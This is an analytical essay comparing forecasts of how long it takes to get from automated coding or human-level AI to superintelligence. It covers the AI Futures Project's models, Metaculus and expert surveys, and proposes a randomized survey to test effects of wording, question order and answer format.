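Kokotajlo later moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, which puts it no later than early 2029. Lifland replied that the difference between their medians had stayed about the same. That difference was four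 years in January, so Lifland's median is probably around early 2033 or before.

Kokotajlo has moved his dates both earlier and later. His median for AGI was 2027 for most of the period from late 2022 to January 2025, then moved to 2028 and, a year later, to December 2030. Several newspapers exaggerated this delay by comparing the year he had once thought most likely with a later median. In a forecast with a long tail, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so this comparison would show a delay even if his forecast had not changed.

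The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Like LEAP's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, this excludes some later dates. It is unclear whether the project's earlier forecasts assumed the same, so part of the latest change may come from the stricter assumption.

#### Dating the first milestone

The August update includes a simple way to estimate when AC will arrive, based on "uplift", or how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes it doubles at regular intervals.

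Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 now and will be 20 at AC, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, those doublings take about 21 months, which puts AC in about May 2028.

His estimate of the current uplift is open to doubt. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, but a METR study measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, figures METR thought were underestimates. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays AC by only a year, to about May 2029. Doubling the doubling time delays AC more, because it doubles the wait to three and a half years.

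The AI Futures Project finds similar AC dates when it extrapolates AI companies' revenue or the length of tasks AI can complete. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the numbers for all three methods.

### How the model makes the gap short

Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less, because the supply of chips limits experiments. Further improvement then comes from what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select useful experiments and learn from the results. An AI with better taste makes more progress with each experiment, and that progress produces an AI with even better taste. As in the general feedback argument, progress accelerates only if these gains outpace the growing difficulty of research.

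The project uses the letter *b* for the time each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes, relative to the previous doubling. If the first takes six months, the total time for *n* doublings is:

6 × (1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ⁿ⁻¹) months

In the model behind *AI 2027*, *b* was about 0.7, so five doublings would take 17 months and an unlimited number would take only 20 months. The newer model has a median *b* of 1.2 with Lifland's settings, so five doublings would take 45 months. In 38% of its simulations, *b* is below 1 and progress accelerates through taste alone.

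These sums leave out growth in chip supply and further gains in coding. The full model includes both, so the gap can be short even when taste alone doesn't cause an explosion. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

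In August, the AI Futures Project lengthened the modelled gap somewhat to account for developers having to train a new system before they can benefit from many software improvements. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also allows for sequential steps that a mathematical model might leave out, by setting a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations.

### The gaps compared

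The median gap in Lifland's row is interpolated between his one-year and three-year chances. The two-year chances for Lifland and Metaculus are also interpolated.

| Forecast | From | To | Median gap | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 33 months | About 43% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 22 months | About 51% |
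| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | About two years | About 48% |
| Researcher surveys, 2012–2023 | HLMI | Superintelligence, as each survey words it | 12–30 years | 10% |

The forecasters mostly measure the time to superintelligence from a less capable AI than the surveys do. An AI that can replace programmers may still be mediocre at law or medicine, whereas HLMI in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasters give four to five times the surveys' probability of superintelligence within two years of the starting milestone, even though starting from a less capable AI should make the gap longer.

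Different definitions of superintelligence explain some of this difference. Lifland's ASI only has to excel at cognitive tasks, while the expert survey covers all professions, including manual ones. But Müller and Bostrom's respondents also gave 10%, for machines that greatly surpass people in only "most professions". Most of the difference therefore seems to be a real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve once it can do much of its own research. The people who build or follow models of that process are probably those who already find rapid improvement plausible.

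As in the survey forecasts, the typical gap between milestones is shorter than the gap between their published medians, because the forecasts have long tails. Lifland's January median for TED-AI was two and a half years after his median for AC, yet he gave roughly even odds of getting from AC to ASI, a later milestone than TED-AI, in about two years.

### The case for a longer gap

Sceptics can accept that AI will keep improving on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmark results reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If Erdil is right, a model that extrapolates those results will predict its milestones too early.

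Removing one obstacle may also expose others. One LEAP expert, quoted by Gizmodo, suspected that the economy contains thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that will "only become legible as other processes are sped up". This argument applies most directly to AI's effects on the economy, but AI research also depends on scarce chips and on training runs that can take months.

The forecasting group FutureSearch worked on the *AI 2027* forecast and expected the wait for superhuman coders to be about three times as long as the other forecasters expected, according to a copy of its later review on Longterm Wiki. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, progress so far has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, so the faster forecast has done better. But that grading mostly covers the years before AI automates research, so it can't test the forecast for the period afterwards, when the gap to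 superintelligence begins.

The model's revisions are another reason for caution about short gaps. When the project replaced the *AI 2027* model, it found that the old one hadn't properly allowed for software improvements becoming harder. The new model predicted later coding automation and a slower advance to superintelligence, and the August revision made the predicted advance slower still. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on the speed of this advance than on the date of AC.

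Forecasters who expect the first milestone early don't always expect the later ones soon after. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected AC sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. Even Kokotajlo's forecasts leave room for an extremely long gap. In December 2025, he gave a 6% chance that AGI would not exist by 2050. If, a month later, he really gave a 90% chance that ASI would arrive by 2195, the two forecasts together imply at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 but superintelligence still doesn't exist in 2195.

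## What a survey asking only about superintelligence would be expected to show

If a survey asked published AI authors only about when superintelligence will arrive, their pooled forecast would probably reach 50% about 15 to 40 years after the date similar researchers give for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Counting from the latest HLMI date, 2042, that is between 2057 and 2082. People who already expect human-level AI within a decade would probably give dates in the 2030s. These ranges and the other predictions below are new estimates based on published answers, and a survey could prove any of them wrong.

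### The date for published AI authors

Adding the 19-year median gap from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to 2042, the 2024 survey's 50% date for HLMI, gives 2061, which is probably too early. A proper calculation needs the full HLMI curve, which the published 2024 results don't include. The missing curve can be approximated by assuming that it kept its 2023 shape but the wait for each probability shrank by a quarter, as the wait for a 50% chance did (from 24 years to 18). If the gap answers also stayed at 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty, the chance of superintelligence reaches 50% in about 2082.

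Respondents won't do this calculation in their heads. Someone with a year for human-level AI in mind will probably add a round number of years to it, which gives a date closer to 2061. Some may treat the two milestones as the same and give an even earlier date. The predicted range therefore starts slightly before 2061 and ends at 2082.

Researchers' views have probably also changed since December 2024. If the wait for HLMI has shrunk by another third, to 12 years from 2026, the same calculation gives about 2074. The wait for superintelligence shrinks by only about a sixth, because much of it is the gap after HLMI, which the calculation assumes is unchanged. That gap may have changed too, although answers about it in ESPAI stayed the same after the release of ChatGPT.

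Because forecasts of when HLMI will arrive keep changing, a new survey would be a better test of the predicted gap between HLMI and superintelligence than of the predicted calendar years. Measuring that gap would require asking a comparable group, in the same month, when they expect HLMI. If the forecast for superintelligence were less than ten years after the one for HLMI, the prediction would be wrong, and ESPAI's answers about the gap would be a poor guide to what researchers say when asked directly for a date. A gap of more than 50 years would also show the prediction to be wrong, and would suggest that respondents had a much harder milestone in mind.

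### If respondents think of occupations

In ESPAI, researchers asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) gave a date of 2098, much later than their date for HLMI. If a question about superintelligence makes researchers think of occupations, they should give an even later date, because machines must be better than people at every job before they can be vastly better at every job. The surveys don't show how much later that date would be.

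ESPAI's answers already conflict on this point. Its gap question is about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and combining the 2023 answers with the HLMI forecast gives a date of about 2090 for such machines. Yet the FAOL group in the same survey didn't expect an even chance of machines being merely better at all occupations until 2116.

Asking directly about "all professions" would show which way of thinking prevails. Respondents should give a later date for "all professions" than for "every task". If the two dates were roughly the same, the effect of asking about occupations would be specific to the FAOL questions, perhaps because respondents first date a series of single jobs.

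### If other people answer

The results could depend even more on who is surveyed than on how the question is worded. The table gives rough expectations for how different groups would answer a direct question in late 2026.

| Respondents | Starting point | Expected 50% date for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI authors, thinking of tasks | HLMI in 2042 | 2057–2082 |
| Published AI authors, thinking of occupations | FAOL in 2098 | After 2098 |
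| Researchers like those in the Cybernews survey | AGI in three to five years | 2030s, possibly earlier or later |
| AI safety leaders like those at the 2026 summit | Automation of over 90% of jobs in 2033 | 2035–2040 |

The range for AI safety leaders is based on a gap of two to seven years, because they probably agree with forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one safety researcher wrote that the AI Futures Project's model was close to his own view of how long the step from weak AGI to superintelligence would take. One comment isn't enough to establish what the 59 attendees think, and their median could quite possibly be after 2045. That would mean they expect early automation but slow progress afterwards.

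The Cybernews row is less certain because the press reports omit most of the answers about superintelligence. The full results could already show whether the row is right.

News coverage may also shift the dates respondents give. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports a similar forecast of a year to eighteen months from Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Journalists look for striking forecasts, so these are weak evidence of what the typical researcher thinks. But a respondent who has just read several of them may find 2060 an oddly late answer.

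### The pattern behind the median

A survey could produce the expected median for the wrong reasons, so other features of the answers also matter. In a survey of published AI authors, the following five features seem likely.

**More people should answer "never" for superintelligence than for HLMI**, because some will accept human-level AI but rule out superintelligence. The "never" share was 4.1% for HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 25% for superintelligence in Etzioni's, so anything from 5% to 25% for superintelligence would be unsurprising. The prediction would look weaker if randomly assigned groups answered "never" no more often for superintelligence than for HLMI. Reliably telling 4% from 10% would take about 280 people in each group.

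**Researchers would probably disagree more about superintelligence than about human-level AI.** The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually develop AI on their own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which determines how long superintelligence takes. Experts can disagree a lot even about a single achievement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

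Dates that are further away usually spread over more years, so the test should compare ratios rather than numbers of years. If the middle half of the waits ran from 10 to 40 years for HLMI and from 20 to 80 for superintelligence, the superintelligence answers would cover twice as many years, but the upper end would be four times the lower in both cases. The prediction is that this ratio will be larger for superintelligence than for HLMI. An equal or smaller ratio would refute it.

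**The fixed-probabilities format should give earlier dates.** In 2023, it halved the expected wait for HLMI compared with the fixed-years format. If the same ratio applied to a combined superintelligence wait of 40 years, the two formats would give about 28 and 57 years. The difference of about 29 years is longer than ESPAI's 19-year median gap, so reporting only one format could hide the gap between HLMI and superintelligence or make it look twice as long. Similar dates from both formats would mean the format effect doesn't extend to superintelligence.

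**People who date both milestones can be expected to put superintelligence clearly later.** The Cybernews survey points this way, and so does a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected between April and July 2026 from 111 current and former officials, military officers and other specialists. Each was asked for 10%, 50% and 90% dates for general intelligence and for superintelligence. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili says most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, "with artificial superintelligence following closely behind".

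These respondents seem to expect a shorter gap than ESPAI's, but they still date superintelligence after human-level AI. They are not a random sample. The researchers found them through professional networks and other respondents' suggestions, and people interested in advanced AI may have been more likely to take part. Among published AI authors, the median gap between each person's two dates should be between 10 and 30 years. A median of less than five years would refute this, as would many respondents dating superintelligence before human-level AI.

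**The gap should be unreliable when different people date each milestone.** Random assignment only partly solves this when the groups are small. Suppose the true median waits are 18 years for HLMI and 24 for superintelligence, and answers vary about as much as they did in the 2023 ESPAI. With 50 people in each group, superintelligence would get the earlier median by chance about 15% of the time.

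When the groups come from different communities, superintelligence can appear to arrive before HLMI even in large samples. This would happen if AI safety leaders dated superintelligence to 2037 and published authors still dated HLMI to 2042. A change of respondents often comes with other changes. The Harvard event survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an ESPAI question to a different audience, but it also added "unimpeded" in parentheses and replaced free numerical answers with ranges. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed to its much higher median. A survey about superintelligence that took its comparison date from ESPAI would have the same problem.

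### Would people give the same date as for AGI?

The main uncertainty is how researchers would respond to the word "superintelligence" without a question about human-level AI next to it. They may treat it as another name for AGI and give a date close to the one they would give for HLMI. Or they may dislike the word and give a later date than they would for a neutral description of the same thing.

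People are likely to use "AGI" and "superintelligence" for some of the same systems. Barfield, writing for the news agency AFP, describes AGI as "human-or-better intelligence", which covers everything from the level of a typical worker to superintelligence. Turner said that AI models were "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, although they still struggled with some common-sense tasks. Someone who uses the word for models that excel in one field may easily use it for a system that is only slightly better than people in every field.

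Surveys also give some indirect evidence that respondents merge the two milestones. Zhang and colleagues' easier definition of human-level AI barely moved the date, so respondents may be giving their general sense of when "very advanced AI" will arrive, however the milestone is defined. If so, the wording "greatly exceeds" would affect the date no more than "almost every" did.

Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid loaded terms such as "artificial intelligence", "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "cognitive system", and they thought even "human-level intelligence" generated resistance. If they were right about such familiar terms, "superintelligence" probably generates more. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". According to Barfield, many researchers regard company leaders' claims about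 imminent human-or-better AI as marketing spin. A respondent who associates the word with these claims might answer "never" or "2200" partly to express disapproval.

The drawback of Müller and Bostrom's new term, HLMI, is that respondents can't understand it until they have read the definition. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom also tried to get people to think about what HLMI would involve by first asking which research approaches might lead to it. Everyone received that question, so the results don't show whether it changed the dates. A survey with a single question about superintelligence would not prepare respondents in this way, so their quick impressions of the word would influence their answers more.

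### Experiments on question order and loaded words

Psychologists have tested similar effects in surveys on other subjects. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage or relationship and with life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when it came second, apparently because people had just been thinking about their relationship. But when the relationship question came first and a short introduction had announced both questions together, the correlation was only 0.18. People seem to have understood the second question as asking about the rest of their life, since they had already reported on their relationship.

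Superintelligence includes human-level ability much as life includes a relationship, so the experiment suggests that asking about both milestones won't always lead respondents to distinguish them. If a question about human-level AI appears on one page and a question about superintelligence on the next, respondents may carry the first date over to the second. If an introduction presents them as two different milestones, respondents will probably look for a difference and may exaggerate it. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment measured the correlation between satisfaction ratings rather than the gap between two dates.

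Loaded words can also change some people's answers but not others'. *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) asked more than 2,000 American adults whether they thought the phenomenon was happening, calling it "global warming" for some and "climate change" for the rest. Among Republicans, 44% of those asked about "global warming" said it was real, compared with 60% of those asked about "climate change". Among Democrats, the figures were 87% and 86%. The terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so their political associations may not explain the whole difference.

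If "superintelligence" works similarly, it will mostly affect researchers who already dislike the subject, and those who take it seriously will give the same date whatever it is called. The word would then increase the share of "never" answers and lengthen the tail of very late dates without moving the median much. Merging should affect the median more, because it requires only inattention, which is common among people who have given the timing of HLMI little thought.

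Both effects could occur in the same survey. Many respondents might give their AGI date while a hostile minority answers "never", which would produce a fairly early median despite a large number of sceptics. Some merging of the two milestones seems more likely than strong resistance, because there are several signs in the surveys that people overlook details in definitions, but no direct evidence that the word "superintelligence" leads them to give later dates. The merging is probably only partial, since a definition such as "vastly better than every human" is hard to miss completely. Partial merging is another reason to expect a smaller gap when separate groups each date one milestone than when the same people date both.

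### A survey to settle the question

An experiment could measure these effects by randomly assigning researchers to one of four sets of questions:

- only the date of superintelligence;
- only the date of human-level AI;
- both, with human-level AI first;
- both, with superintelligence first.

The survey would split each of the four groups in half by answer format, fixed-years or fixed-probabilities, and split each half evenly again by whether the definitions are about tasks or occupations. This gives 16 groups.

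The definitions should differ only in what the experiment is meant to test. In the tasks version, human-level AI could mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence could mean machines that do every task *vastly* better than the best humans, also at a lower cost. The occupations version would replace "every task" with "every occupation". The superintelligence definition should leave out ESPAI's "or vastly cheaper", because a fall in price alone could satisfy it. All versions should include the same instruction about whether to allow for wars and other disruptions to science.

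To test whether people resist the word "superintelligence", the survey should show that term to half of the people asked about superintelligence and a neutral label, such as "Milestone B", to the other half, with the same definition. Every respondent should also estimate the chance that the milestone will ever happen. This would make "never" answers easier to interpret and let doubters in the fixed-years format express their view.

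The fixed-years questions need to cover longer periods than ESPAI's did, so that the 50% dates for superintelligence depend less on fitted curves. Periods such as 10, 30 and 100 years would help, but the researchers should use the same ones for both milestones. Otherwise, the influence of the longer periods on respondents' answers could be mistaken for a real gap between the milestones' dates.

A sample the size of the 2024 ESPAI's, 1,580 respondents, would be enough for the main comparisons. Each of the four sets of questions would go to about 395 people. If answers varied as much as in 2023 and the median wait for human-level AI was 18 years, the survey would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the wait for superintelligence was about 24 years or longer. Each of the 16 smaller groups would have only about 99 people, so the survey could miss subtle interactions between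 wording, order and format.

The researchers could increase statistical power by putting the two questions on separate pages, with no introduction that mentions both and no way to go back. Respondents asked about both milestones would then see the same first page as those asked about only one, so the researchers could combine their first answers with those of the single-question groups, giving about 790 people for each milestone. A survey with a smaller budget could drop the single-question groups and still compare first answers.

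### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Separate groups give similar dates for both milestones, but people who date both put superintelligence much later | Respondents merge the terms unless something draws attention to the difference |
| Separate groups show about the same gap as people who date both | Respondents notice the definition even without a comparison |
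| The word "superintelligence" gives later dates or more "never" answers than "Milestone B" | The word provokes resistance |
| Both labels give equally late dates | Respondents find the milestone itself difficult |
| The second date depends strongly on which question came first | Respondents calculate the second date from the first |
| Occupations give later dates than tasks for both milestones | The difference between HLMI and FAOL carries over to superintelligence |
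| Occupations delay human-level AI but not superintelligence | Respondents don't think of superintelligence as a matter of doing jobs |

Varying the order of the questions is a useful way to test whether respondents merge the two milestones. Suppose a respondent thinks "very advanced AI" will arrive in 2045. If she is asked about human-level AI first, she answers 2045 and then gives a later date for superintelligence, perhaps 2060. If she is asked about superintelligence first, she answers 2045 and then gives an earlier date for human-level AI, perhaps 2035. Both dates are earlier when the superintelligence question comes first, even though her view of AI hasn't changed. A respondent with a clear idea of each milestone would give the same two dates in either order.

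The last row of the table would be hard to fit into a single timeline. If asking about occupations gave a date of 2098 for human-level AI but the date for superintelligence stayed at 2070, separate groups would have placed superintelligence before human-level AI, even though random assignment made the groups comparable. Answers from people who dated both could then show whether the reversal disappears when respondents see the two definitions together, or whether some of them give an earlier date for machines vastly better than everyone at every job than for machines that are merely better.
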